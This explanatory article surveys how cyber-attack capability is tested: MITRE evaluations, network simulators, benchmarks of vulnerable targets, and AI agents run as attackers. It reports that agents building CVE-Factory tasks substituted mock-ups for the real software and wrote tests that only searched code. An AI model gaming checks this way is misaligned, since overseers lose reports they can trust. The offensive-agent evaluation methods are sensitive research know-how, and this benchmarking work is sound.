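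MITRE names the group months before the test, and vendors configure their products to detect that group. They can also change the configuration during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that results. Such a detection shows that the vendor can make the product detect an attack the vendor has been told about, but a customer using the normal settings may not get the same result.

For years, MITRE published no overall scores. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the tests as collaborative and says that readers will find no "scores, rankings, or ratings". Vendors calculated their own percentages from the raw results, and these depended heavily on what they counted. IT-Administrator points out that only the top two detection categories show staff what the attacker was trying to do and how. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several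 detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%. MITRE has since changed its measures several times, so results from different rounds are not comparable.

The 2025 round, which MITRE (2025) published on 10 December, was the first to include an attack on cloud services. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, counts 11 vendors, down from nearly 30 in some earlier rounds. Chelmo works for Exabeam, a security company whose products connect to those of the tested vendors. SentinelOne (2025) did not take part, saying it wanted to prioritise its product work. MITRE attributes changes in participation to the programme's natural rhythm and to how vendors balance their products and the market's needs.

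*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the market research firm Forrester, reports that in one test from that round, three products blocked activity they should have allowed. It also reports that MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker abused trust between login systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. A product that raised an alert for every administrative change of this kind would have caught the attacker and scored well on a count of detected steps alone, but it would also have interrupted the company's own administrators with false alarms.

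MITRE has promised significant changes for 2026. Its announcement of an information session in March described "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score should make products within the round easier to compare, but not with results from earlier years. Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part, and claimed in the same press release that it had useful detections for 100% of the attack steps in 2024. The release includes a notice that results come from a controlled test environment and may not reflect performance in all real environments.

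Vendors can now also join PIVOT, a programme run by the British testing company SE Labs. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have done so. If the large vendors split between the two programmes, buyers will be able to compare fewer products against the same attack.

### Why a replay says little about the attacker

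The completion rate of a scripted replay mostly measures how well the script fits the network. People have already done the difficult parts of the attack before the test begins, by choosing the methods, putting them in order and supplying the missing details. A Caldera profile that copies an elite espionage group will run just as well when a trainee starts it as when an expert does. If the script fails because a password has changed, that is weak evidence of how the group would have done, since its members would probably have looked for another way in.

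A replay is useful for testing defences because its script is fixed. Suppose a company's monitoring detects six of twelve actions, then nine after the company rewrites its alert rules. If the script and the network stayed the same, the new rules are the likely reason for the improvement. The company could not draw this conclusion if the attacker had also been free to change its methods between runs.

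A missed action is usually stronger evidence than a detected one. Scripted attacks tend to be noisier than real ones, and the defenders may know about the attack in advance. If the monitoring misses an action that ran as intended, it will probably miss a careful intruder who does the same thing. A detection shows only that the monitoring caught the scripted version of the technique.

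## Simulating a network in software

In a simulator, the machines exist only as entries in a program's memory, and an "exploit" is a rule that changes one of those entries, often after a random draw. The attacker chooses every move, unlike in a scripted replay, which runs a fixed sequence of moves on real machines.

Three simulators appear often in research. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, which models lateral movement after a break-in. Network Attack Simulator (NASim), which trains automated penetration testers, originated in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019). CybORG mainly trains defenders and is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes these challenges as a way to encourage the development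 of autonomous defenders.

### The model behind a simulator

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the usual mathematical form, a Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of possible network states, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* takes the network from state *s* to state *s′*. R contains the rewards, which are points for good or bad results, and γ discounts later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. An attacker rarely sees the whole state, so the model must also include a set of possible observations and the probability of each one.

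In CyberBattleSim, the attacker starts with one machine and sees only what it has discovered so far. At each step it can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or connect to one, for instance with a stolen password. Each vulnerability has a condition for when it applies, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. The reward for taking a machine is that machine's value.

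NASim has separate actions for scanning, exploiting a service and gaining higher privileges. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extends it and adds a matching network of virtual machines. In this version, the attacker sees the hosts it has found and what its scans have revealed about their operating systems and services. Each step carries a small penalty, and the attacker gains points only for privileged access to a host with sensitive data.

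In CAGE 2, the most widely used of the CAGE challenges, the learning agent is the defender. It protects 13 hosts and observes 52 bits at each step, four per host, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). It loses points on every turn for each host where the attacker has privileged access, and it also loses points for disruptive repairs.

### A network of three hosts

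Suppose a network has three hosts in a line, A, B and C. Each can be unknown to the attacker, discovered or compromised, so the model has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The attacker starts knowing only about A, and compromising a host reveals the next one. Under these rules, only four of the 27 states can occur: the starting state and the states after one, two and three successful exploits.

Each exploit succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failure leaves the state unchanged. After every attempt, the attacker sees the status of the hosts it knows about. It loses 1 point per attempt and gains 10 for compromising C.

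The chance that all three exploits work on the first try is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. An attacker that can retry needs 3.75 attempts on average, so its average score is 6.25. With a limit of five attempts, it reaches C about 94% of the time.

That last figure assumes that each attempt is independent, which is reasonable if exploits fail because of temporary glitches. But if the 0.8 came from a survey in which 80% of such machines were unpatched, a second attempt on a patched machine will fail just like the first, and the attacker's chance of reaching C stays at 51.2% however often it tries. The model's designer has to decide which meaning is right, and a reader who sees only "success probability: 0.8" can't tell which one the designer chose.

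### What the model leaves out

On a real network, an exploit often has to make the victim's machine connect back to the attacker before the attacker can give it commands. If a firewall blocks this connection, the exploit has worked but the attacker can't control the machine. The three-host model doesn't include this condition. Adding it would give each host four possible conditions and the network 64 states.

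The attacker may also control a machine that lacks a tool the attacker needs. In the virtual-machine version of NASimEmu, the attacker looks for new hosts by running ping, which comes with both Linux and Windows by default. That search would fail on a stripped-down machine without ping. To account for this, the three-host model would have to record whether each host has the tool, which doubles the conditions per host to eight and brings the total to 512 states. A designer cannot add every detail of a real machine to the model in this way.

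Janisch and colleagues acknowledge their simulator's simplifications. An exploit always works if the matching service is running. A firewall between two parts of the network blocks either all traffic or none. The simulator has no active defender. Attackers also cannot store and reuse passwords, so the Equifax intruders could not have reached the other databases under these rules.

Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, add two problems that better exploit rules would not fix. Many simulators make attackers, defenders and ordinary users take turns, although on a real network they act at the same time and their actions take anywhere from seconds to minutes. Some simulators also supply what the workshop called "magic" observations, such as a flag that marks a host as compromised. A real defender must infer this from logs and alerts alone, so an agent that learns to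 rely on the flag may be useless on a real network even if it does very well in the simulator.

Microsoft calls CyberBattleSim "simplistic" and considers this partly a safety feature, because an attacker trained in it can't be used directly against a real network. A high score was therefore never meant to predict a successful attack on one.

### Speed and exact repetition

Simulators are popular mainly because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, takes a great many trials. Janisch and colleagues ran 256 simulated networks at once and completed 204,800 steps in about six minutes on two processor cores. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders on 2 million simulated steps in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). Their range of virtual machines allowed one step every 30 seconds, so the same training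 would have taken almost two years there.

Simulators are also good for studying how attackers make decisions. In one small CyberBattleSim network, the best possible attack takes about 20 actions. People needed about 50 on their first attempt, and an agent choosing at random took about 500 in the run Microsoft shows. Every attacker has the same actions available, so the differences come from how well each one chooses among them.

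An attacker that plays the same network repeatedly can also get good results by memorizing the winning sequence, so researchers should test agents on networks they did not train on. Janisch and colleagues did this with two agent designs that had performed about equally well in training. The design that applied the same learned rules to every host did better on new networks than the one that learned separate rules for each position in its list of hosts.

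With a fixed random seed, a simulator can also repeat a run exactly, which running machines cannot guarantee. This makes it easier to find bugs and to compare two agents under the same random conditions. But the simulator also repeats its own errors, so two laboratories could get identical scores from a faulty program. In CAGE 2, Emerson and colleagues found that some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked, some successful attacks did not reliably lower the defender's score, and the defender's observations sometimes omitted an intrusion.

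The same researchers wrote MiniCAGE, a version of CAGE 2 that ran up to about 950 times as fast. To check it, they played six pairings of attacker and defender 500 times each in both programs, and the scores had a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE behaves like CAGE 2, but the researchers did not compare either program with a running network.

More runs do not correct a wrong exploit success rate either. Ten thousand runs of the three-host example would put the attacker's first-try success rate within about one percentage point of 51.2%, but if the exploits work only half the time, the true rate is 12.5%.

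### From the simulator to running machines

One way to check a simulator is to train an agent in it and then run the agent on real or virtual machines. Outsiders could not do this with CybORG. Its developers said they had built an emulator, a version with running machines, but Janisch and colleagues report that the developers never published it and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it.

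Janisch and colleagues ran the check for NASimEmu on ten virtual hosts, including the router and the attacker's own machine. Their agent had trained on simulated networks of the same type. Within 17 steps it broke into a first host, moved through the network and recovered the sensitive data. Some connections and exploits failed for no clear reason. A failed action left the agent's observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again, which got it past these failures. On a patched machine, the same behavior would tend to make it keep repeating an exploit that could never work.

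The paper concludes that this verifies the simulator's realism, but that conclusion is too strong. The paper describes one successful run and gives no success rate. The researchers also built the virtual machines to match the simulator, with five exploitable services and a ready-made exploit for each. The run shows that the simulator's actions can correspond to real commands, but not how often a plan that works in simulation would work on a network someone else built.

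The PenGym paper, which *NASimJax* (2026) lists among related work, describes PenGym as a "realistic training environment" for penetration-testing agents. To support that claim, researchers would need to compare the same agent's success rate in simulation and on running machines, across many networks.

Even moving a trained attacker between simulators is hard. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attackers in a simulator called CyberWheel and tested them in NetSecGame without retraining. With a hand-written translation between the two simulators' observations and actions, the attacker's win rate fell from 99.1% to 47.4%. Adding a learned translation gave a smaller drop, from 60.5% to 45.2%, but only because that attacker was worse to begin with. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel, the attacker won all 20 games with the learned translation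 and none without it.

Saika and colleagues also compared their attackers with one suited to NASim's virtual machines. The mix of action types was similar, with a divergence of 0.085, where 0 means identical. However, two attackers can use scans and exploits in the same proportions and still succeed at very different rates. The researchers leave full results on running machines to future work.

Nyberg and colleagues provide much better evidence, although they tested defenders rather than attackers. They trained their agents in simulation and then had them defend a network of 37 virtual machines in two-hour episodes. They ran 134 episodes, including some with simple defenders for comparison. The attack tool Lore tried to take over the machines. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and was penalized for both the attacker's successes and the disruption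 it caused itself. The table gives average penalties with simulated office workers on the network, where lower is better. The "guided" attacker directly targeted a payroll server, while the "exploratory" one attacked more widely.

| Defender | Cost against exploratory attacker | Cost against guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule: respond to every recognised alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
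| Trained in a simulator with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained in a simulator with 1% false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The agent that trained with perfect alerts did worse than no defender, because it kept shutting down machines over false alarms. Adding a few errors to the simulated alerts cut the cost by 40% against one attacker and 56% against the other. The simulated error rate of 1% was still too low. With the office workers active, the real network produced false alerts at an average rate of 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity. The exact costs are uncertain, since only five people took part and each agent had about 30 episodes spread over all the conditions. The study compares defenders only within the range, so it does not show how much each one's performance dropped outside the simulator.

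The researchers' list of mishaps shows that the details missing from a simulator can be ordinary. Some shutdown commands never ran because a message queue was full. An early version of the command for isolating a machine also blocked that machine's alerts. The simulated office workers switched machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers disabled that ability. Someone had also forgotten to install monitoring on the attacker's first machine, so the defenders could never expel the attacker, although they could in the simulator.

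Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has supported a similar project, which moved a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to a system of virtual machines and hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the move had some success after a lot of engineering work, but they give no success rate.

### ARENA and the cause of a failure

When an agent fails in a new environment, it is often unclear which change caused the failure. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the attack and the rules fixed while changing only the environment or what the defender sees of it. The experiment is more limited than the proposal, using a list of 11 events that the researchers wrote out in three log formats instead of a running network. Five events belong to a ransomware attack, three are harmless activities that resemble it, and three are unrelated.

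Two simple rule-based defenders detected all five malicious events in every format. The researchers also checked whether each defender identified the program responsible, or the machine if there was no program to name. Both did so every time in two of the formats. In the third, osquery, which puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, one defender got only three of the five right. The other joined the rows and got all five, so the logs contained the necessary information and the first defender failed because it could not combine the rows.

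The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 once. It detected all five events in the first two formats but only one in osquery. A single run is weak evidence about the model, but testing this defender on only the first two formats would have shown no missed events.

Researchers could apply the same method to simulators by carrying out one attack in the simulator and on running machines, then comparing the two after every step to find where the simulator's prediction first goes wrong. Barbieri and colleagues have not done this. They have written a detailed plan for a test on a mobile phone network, where the defender would see radio measurements instead of computer logs, but they say they have not run it.

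## Building vulnerable targets and what it costs

A target made from real software has the details a simulator leaves out. But the builders have to find an old, vulnerable version, get it running, and show that an attack on it can succeed.

### Forty web applications built by hand

A team led from the University of Illinois assembled *CVE-Bench*, a set of 40 flaws in real web applications, to test how well AI agents can exploit them (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). They considered every entry that appeared between 1 May and 14 June 2024 in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds details such as severity ratings to CVE entries. They kept web application flaws rated "critical", which means at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. They then dropped flaws in software that was not free and open source, flaws that depended on a particular platform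 such as Windows, and flaws for which they could not reproduce the attack.

The builders put each remaining application into containers. Usually one container runs the website and another runs its database, if it has one. Some tasks need more containers for supporting services. Some attacks only work when another user opens a malicious page, so the builders also simulated the victim for these. They set random passwords for the administrator and database accounts to discourage agents from guessing them.

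Finally, the builders attacked every application themselves. A target can run normally and still be useless as a test, for instance because someone installed a patched version by mistake or a setting disables the flawed feature. A working reference exploit rules this out. The builders adapted a published exploit if there was one. Otherwise they wrote one from the description of the flaw and the patch, since the lines the developers changed show where the flaw was. One task uses a WordPress plug-in for online courses that failed to check users' permissions. The builders found the unprotected page by reading the patch and wrote an exploit that deletes records from the database.

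A reference exploit proves that a target has at least one way in, but there may be others. In CVE-Bench's payroll application, an agent got in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. The benchmark allows this because an agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight standard attack goals.

According to Zhu and colleagues, setting up an application and completing its exploit typically takes 5 to 24 person-hours. For 40 tasks, that is 200 to 960 person-hours, or 5 to 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. The true total is probably well inside this range, since the tasks can't all have been the easiest or the hardest. However, the estimate doesn't appear to include time spent on the graders or on flaws that the team gave up on.

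Older work suggests a similar rate. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost 10 hours per flaw.

### What the exclusions remove

CVE-Bench excludes closed-source software, so it lacks many of the products that companies buy. The remaining targets are probably also easier to attack, because an attacker can study open-source code for weaknesses in advance and an AI model may have seen it in training. Leaving out Windows-only flaws matters little for assessing attacks on public websites, but much more for attacks on company networks, many of which use Windows to manage staff accounts and computers.

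Dropping flaws that the team could not reproduce has a less predictable effect. The description may have been too vague, the old software version may have disappeared from the internet, or the flaw may have been very hard to exploit. Only the last reason would clearly make the remaining set easier than average. The severity threshold also tends to make the set easier, because a flaw gets a higher rating if it is easy to exploit. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many CVEs they dropped for each reason, so readers cannot estimate the size of these effects.

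Because the window is short, the mix of software also depends on what people happened to publish in those weeks. Eleven of the 40 flaws are in WordPress or its plug-ins. Another seven are in AI applications, and three of those are in the same program.

A success rate on CVE-Bench is best treated as an estimate of how often an agent can exploit critical flaws that are found in open-source web applications and that a skilled person could reproduce in about three days or less. It may not predict well how the same agent would do against a commercial product or a Windows network.

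### Rebuilding known flaws with AI agents

Ullah and colleagues tried to automate the builders' work with CVE-GENIE. Given a CVE number, the system collects the vulnerable version of the code, any security notices and the patch. AI agents then install the software, write an exploit, and write a checking program that runs the exploit and prints a flag only if the attack worked. Critic agents review each of these three steps and can send work back.

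The critics matter because a bad checking program can look fine. For a flaw that crashes a text-processing library, the first version of the program only searched the output for the name of the error, so an exploit could have passed by printing that name. After a critic objected, the next version also checked that the library was a vulnerable version and that the error came from the right file.

CVE-GENIE tried to reproduce 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025, with up to three attempts at each. It succeeded on 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. It used OpenAI models that are now more than a year old, so it would probably do better with current models.

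CVE-GENIE's success rate was 72.8% for libraries and frameworks, 44.6% for web applications and 17.6% for desktop applications. Some failures had little to do with the flaws. CVE-GENIE can only type commands, so it can't click through a graphical interface. It also failed on every CVE in the forum software Discourse, because the installation instructions were on an outside website that the agents could not open. A benchmark made from the 428 successes would contain few desktop applications and no Discourse, even if attackers found both easy to break into.

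*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three of the best available agents on 80 web CVEs. The agents did well on simple library flaws but consistently failed when a service had several components and required a login. In CVE-Bench, 24 of the 40 tasks have both a login page and a separate database, so these agents probably could not have built most of the benchmark.

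Newer agents can handle some of these cases. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system succeeded slightly more often on targets with two containers than on those with one. Most of the two-container targets paired an application with a database in a standard setup, while many single-container targets had unusual low-level flaws. With three or four containers, the system succeeded less often than with one.

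CVE-Factory builds tasks in which an agent has to repair a flaw, but the same targets can also be used for attack tasks. Agents write one test for the flaw and another for the application's normal functions. The flaw test must fail on the vulnerable version, and the function test must pass. Both must pass after the system applies a reference repair. The process takes 48 minutes on average, and CVE-Factory ran 20 in parallel.

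Because agents wrote the tests, the researchers also inspected the results by hand. Of the 499 successes CVE-Factory claimed on CVEs from May to December 2025, 187 (37%) failed the inspection. In 94 cases, the agents had built a mock-up in place of the real software. The real software was unavailable for 42 of these, but the agents could have used it for the other 52. In another 51 cases, the test searched the code for certain text instead of attacking the running program.

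A mock-up can pass every automatic test and still ruin a benchmark, because an attacker that breaks into a substitute made of a few files hasn't shown that it can find the same flaw among hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Luo and colleagues traced most of these failures to early decisions. In one case, the first agent noted that it had selected only one file "due to repository complexity". Later agents tended to accept such decisions, and the agent assigned to find and remove mock-ups sometimes did too.

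The researchers then gave a judging model stricter instructions to ignore the other agents' justifications. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 500 CVEs. This is a very good result if the team had not used any of those 500 to improve the instructions. If it holds up on new cases, a model could do most of the inspection as well.

An agent can also write a first draft for a person to finish. *NICE* (2026) presents a standard recipe format that records the vulnerable software, its configuration, the exploit and the test. Once a recipe works, anyone can rebuild the target from it without using an AI model. In an experiment with 110 CVEs, an inexpensive model wrote recipes at an average cost of $0.73 per CVE. An independent evaluator accepted 60 of them, so each accepted recipe cost about $1.34. The other 50 may still save people some work, because a failed draft can contain the right software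 version and much of the configuration.

### Joining single flaws into a network

A range needs several flaws that an attacker can exploit in sequence, and putting vulnerable machines on the same network does not guarantee this. Suppose the flaw in a public web server only lets an attacker read files, but the next exploit has to run from a machine inside the network. The attacker can't launch that exploit from the web server, so the attack ends there. *RangeFactory*, from August 2026, describes a system that finds flaws that can be exploited in sequence and builds networks around them.

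RangeFactory begins with 257 ready-made environments, each containing one vulnerability. They come from CVE-Factory and from Vulhub, a public collection. An AI agent attacks each environment and has to achieve a hidden objective, which a separate program verifies. Another agent then uses the access gained to test what else an attacker could do, such as running commands, reading files or reaching other machines. For each flaw, the system records what the exploit needs, what it grants and which steps worked. It relies only on abilities that the agent has tested. This stage succeeded for 239 of the 257 environments. The other 18 had missing files or behaved inconsistently.

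The system also generates network layouts. The experiment used five, each with three layers, such as a public-facing layer, an internal application network and a data network. Each layer has one place for a vulnerable machine. Every layout comes in four sizes, from about 7 to about 50 visible machines. The additional machines run ordinary services and are not part of the intended attack, but an attacker has to spend time ruling them out.

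RangeFactory then fills the three places in order. It checks that the flaws already in the chain give the attacker what the next exploit needs, and that the network's rules allow the exploit to work. For example, it rejects a combination if the exploit needs a file that the attacker could not deliver. It kept 1,840 of 23,789 proposals and rejected the other 92.3% without starting any machines.

Finally, the system deploys each of the 1,840 candidates, and an agent attacks it from beginning to end. The agent has the recorded steps for each exploit but must adapt them to the new network and reach three hidden objectives in the right order. If it fails, another agent diagnoses whether the attack or the combination of flaws is at fault. The attacking agent tries again if the attack was at fault; otherwise, the system records the conflict between the flaws so that it can avoid it in future. The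 process produced 1,148 working ranges, or 62.4% of the candidates.

Starting a candidate and completing the first check took 16.2 minutes on average. The 1,840 candidates took about 500 machine-hours in total, or 26 minutes for each range that passed.

The researchers tested whether the matching and the final attack were both necessary. When they combined flaws at random, only 4.0% of 200 proposals became ranges that an agent could complete. With full matching, 60.0% did. Of the 200 fully matched ranges, 190 passed the checks that every machine was running and connected, but an agent completed only 120, even after retries. Builders relying on the checks alone would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated way through them.

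### How many different tests there are

The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 distinct chains of flaws, because each chain appears in all four network sizes. This repetition lets researchers measure how much harder an attack becomes when there are more machines to search. But an agent that can't exploit the flaw in the first layer will fail all four versions for the same reason.

The researchers therefore count the 287 chains, not the 1,148 ranges, as independent when they estimate uncertainty. This cautious method gives a margin of 8 percentage points on either side of an agent's score. Treating every range as independent would have halved the margin to 4 points and made the scores look more precise than they are. Even the 287 chains overlap, because they draw on 213 flaws that each appear in four positions on average. An agent that is good at exploiting a few common flaws will therefore gain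 points in many chains.

The researchers also commissioned an independent audit of 150 randomly chosen ranges, which found that 146 (97.3%) kept the original vulnerability's behaviour and 142 (94.7%) matched the records of what each exploit requires and grants. If the other ranges are similar, about 30 of the 1,148 contain an altered vulnerability and about 60 have an inaccurate record. The inaccurate records are less serious because an agent still completed every attack.

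The auditors checked the vulnerability's behaviour against the earlier attack on the single environment. If that environment was already a mock-up when RangeFactory received it, they could have missed this. Luo and colleagues found many mock-ups among CVE-Factory's claimed successes, so it would be worth comparing a sample with the original software too.

### Selecting for what an agent can solve

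RangeFactory only accepts a range if an AI agent can complete it, which may fill the benchmark with ranges that suit AI agents. The checking agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had one hour and 300 turns. If a chain required something that such agents do badly, RangeFactory would probably have discarded it, even if a human attacker could have done it easily. RangeFactory discarded 692 candidates, so the effect could be large.

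To estimate how many of the rejected ranges were solvable, the researchers gave 150 of them to a second model, Kimi-K3, with the same instructions and limits. It completed 12 (8.0%), which suggests that the first model wrongly rejected about 55 ranges in total. However, Kimi-K3 is also an AI agent and may have the same weaknesses as the first model. Asking human experts to attack some of the remaining 138 would be a better test.

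The selection is less severe than it sounds because the checking agent had instructions that the agents under test do not get, so a range that was easy for it can still be hard for them. Kimi-K3, the best of four models on the finished benchmark, completed only 55.7% of the ranges even when it knew which flaw was on which machine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had done the checking, came third, so the selection didn't obviously favour it. The selection could still favour AI agents over human attackers, but the benchmark has no human results to test this.

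Hand-built benchmarks have a similar problem. CVE-Bench contains only flaws that its builders managed to exploit, so it leaves out those they couldn't exploit in a reasonable time. ExploitGym avoids this by keeping tasks that nobody has solved, but some of those may be impossible.

### Hand-built and generated targets compared

| | Built by hand: CVE-Bench | Rebuilt by agents: CVE-Factory | Assembled from parts: RangeFactory |
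|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5–24 person-hours per task | 48 minutes of agents' time per task, plus inspection | 26 machine-minutes per accepted range, plus the cost of the parts |
| Diversity | 40 flaws, all in web applications | 190 tasks from 153 code repositories in its published benchmark | 287 chains of three flaws, each in four network sizes |
| Realism | Real applications, one at a time | Real software if the inspection catches the mock-ups | Real flaws in invented networks of Linux containers |
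| Proof of solvability | The builders wrote a working exploit | The flaw test fails before the repair and passes after it | An agent completed the whole attack |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable. RangeFactory's 500 machine-hours exclude both building the single environments and attacking them. Building the 239 usable environments by hand at CVE-Bench's pace would have taken roughly 1,200 to 5,700 person-hours. The researchers also did not record how long they spent on the reusable parts of the system, such as the programs that verify each type of objective. Once these parts exist, though, another hundred ranges would take very little work, whereas another hundred tasks like those in CVE-Bench would take 500 to 2,400 person-hours.

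Automation also favours some kinds of software over others. Luo and colleagues chose CVEs for their system by ranking them on how easy they looked to reproduce. A CVE gained 30 points if a public exploit existed. It lost 50 if the flaw was in a device's built-in software and 30 if it was in an operating system such as Windows or macOS. These penalties make sense for a system that runs on Linux containers, but they leave the generated set without many of the targets that the hand-built set also lacks, so combining the two would give a larger benchmark with much the same gaps.

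People still need to inspect the targets. At half an hour each, checking all 499 of CVE-Factory's claimed successes would take about 250 person-hours, more than the low estimate for building the whole of CVE-Bench. The inspection is still worthwhile because it would leave 312 usable targets, compared with CVE-Bench's 40. Without it, more than a third of the tasks in the published benchmark would be faulty.

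People are also needed to design networks in which the attacker doesn't have to exploit another software flaw at every step. RangeFactory can hide a password for an attacker to find, but it still puts a CVE in each of its three layers, whereas the Equifax intruders needed a CVE only to get in. *AgentCyberRange* comes closer to the Equifax case, but experts had to design each of its networks.

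## Running an AI agent as the attacker

Once a target works, testers have to connect an agent to it and decide how much help, time and money the agent gets. These choices can affect results substantially. On the web attacks in *AgentCyberRange*, hints raised the best system's score by 17 percentage points, compared with a gap of 1.5 points between the two best systems.

### The agent loop

The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the objective, the target's address and the rules. The model replies with a command, which the scaffold runs on a machine set aside for the attacker. The scaffold adds the output to a transcript, and the model reads the transcript and issues its next command. This continues until the agent submits the right answer, gives up or reaches a limit.

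Testers often set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model rereads the transcript before every command, and the tokens it rereads usually count towards the limit. Once the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, each further command uses at least that many, so a limit of 50 million tokens allows at most 500 such commands.

A long attack can also produce more text than the model can read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have the model summarise the earlier part of the transcript once the transcript passes 130,000 tokens. If a summary leaves out a stolen password, the agent may have to find it again.

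A model's settings can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 50 CTF tasks and varied only the model's settings. When they raised the maximum reply length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, GPT-4.1 solved 10 tasks instead of 20. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made little difference to GPT-4.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 did best at the highest temperature. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

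The wording of the prompt can determine whether the agent attempts a task at all. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks with three prompts. With the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 stopped within six messages on 18 tasks. The researchers excluded that run because it contained no valid attempts, but kept the model's runs with the other two prompts. Judged only by its score on the excluded run, Grok 4.20 would have looked like a very weak attacker.

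### Scaffolds and tools

McFadyen and colleagues use one simple scaffold for every model, which may understate the ability of models that would do better in another. AgentCyberRange uses the developer's own scaffold where there is one, so GPT-5.5 runs in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but readers can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's lead is due to Codex.

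A scaffold designed for hacking does not always help. AgentCyberRange tested PentestGPT-V2, a specialised penetration-testing agent, on some cases that had defeated every other agent, with the same tools and budget. PentestGPT-V2 also failed. In one case, the agents broke into a company wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords that would have let them into the next system. Using only cases that the other agents had failed makes this a harsh test of PentestGPT-V2, but the result suggests that the general-purpose scaffolds were not the main problem.

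Incalmo, by Brian Singer and colleagues, puts a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses the next action, such as scanning part of the network or taking over a machine, and specialised sub-agents turn that choice into commands and run them. The test networks, called MHBench, each contain several machines, so the model still has to plan an attack with many stages.

When this layer handles the commands, a test measures whether a model can plan an attack. Running the same model with and without the layer would show how many of its failures come from issuing commands. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that the layer hides one of the main ways in which agents fail. Their agents had to issue the commands themselves, and even successful runs contained many errors. One agent needed four attempts to prepare a machine, first because of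 faulty syntax and then because it lacked permission. Another used nine attempts and 53,000 tokens on a single step.

The objection is right for tests of what a model can do by itself. But an attacker could build such a layer once and use it against many networks, so a developer testing for the worst case should include one.

The tools installed on the attacker's machine also affect how many tasks an agent solves. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, from April 2026, tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, using D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which several agents divide the planning and the work. The success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher on a machine running Kali Linux, a version made for security testing, with more than 100 added tools than on an ordinary Ubuntu Linux machine. The tools and the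 choice of model had the largest effects in the study, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks.

NYU CTF Bench consists of tasks from a university-level competition. *Cybench* (2024) points out that most of these tasks were public before the training cutoff of the first models tested on them, which must also be true of the newer models in the April study. Some models may therefore have memorized solutions. This is a reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it matters less for the comparison between Kali and Ubuntu, because the tasks were the same on both.

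Agents may not use the specialized tools they are given. In AgentCyberRange, every agent had Kali's common tools, some extra ones chosen by the researchers and short instructions for using them. On the web tasks, most agents still relied on general-purpose programs for sending web requests and running Python code. Only GPT-5.5 made visible use of a tool that searches for hidden pages.

A well-equipped machine is usually the right choice, because Kali is free and any real attacker could install it. A bare machine is mainly useful for testing whether a model can write its own tools. In either case, testers should publish the list of installed software, since a difference of 9.5 points could easily reverse the ranking of two models.

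### Hints

In the zero-day setting, the agent gets no description of the flaw. In the one-day setting, it gets a public description, such as the text of a CVE entry. The names come from how many days defenders have had to fix a flaw since learning of it.

Whether a one-day or a zero-day test is more realistic depends on the target. A one-day test would suit a company that is slow to install patches, because attackers can use public warnings about flaws, as Equifax's intruders did with the Struts flaw. A zero-day test is better for judging whether an agent could break into a system with every known flaw patched.

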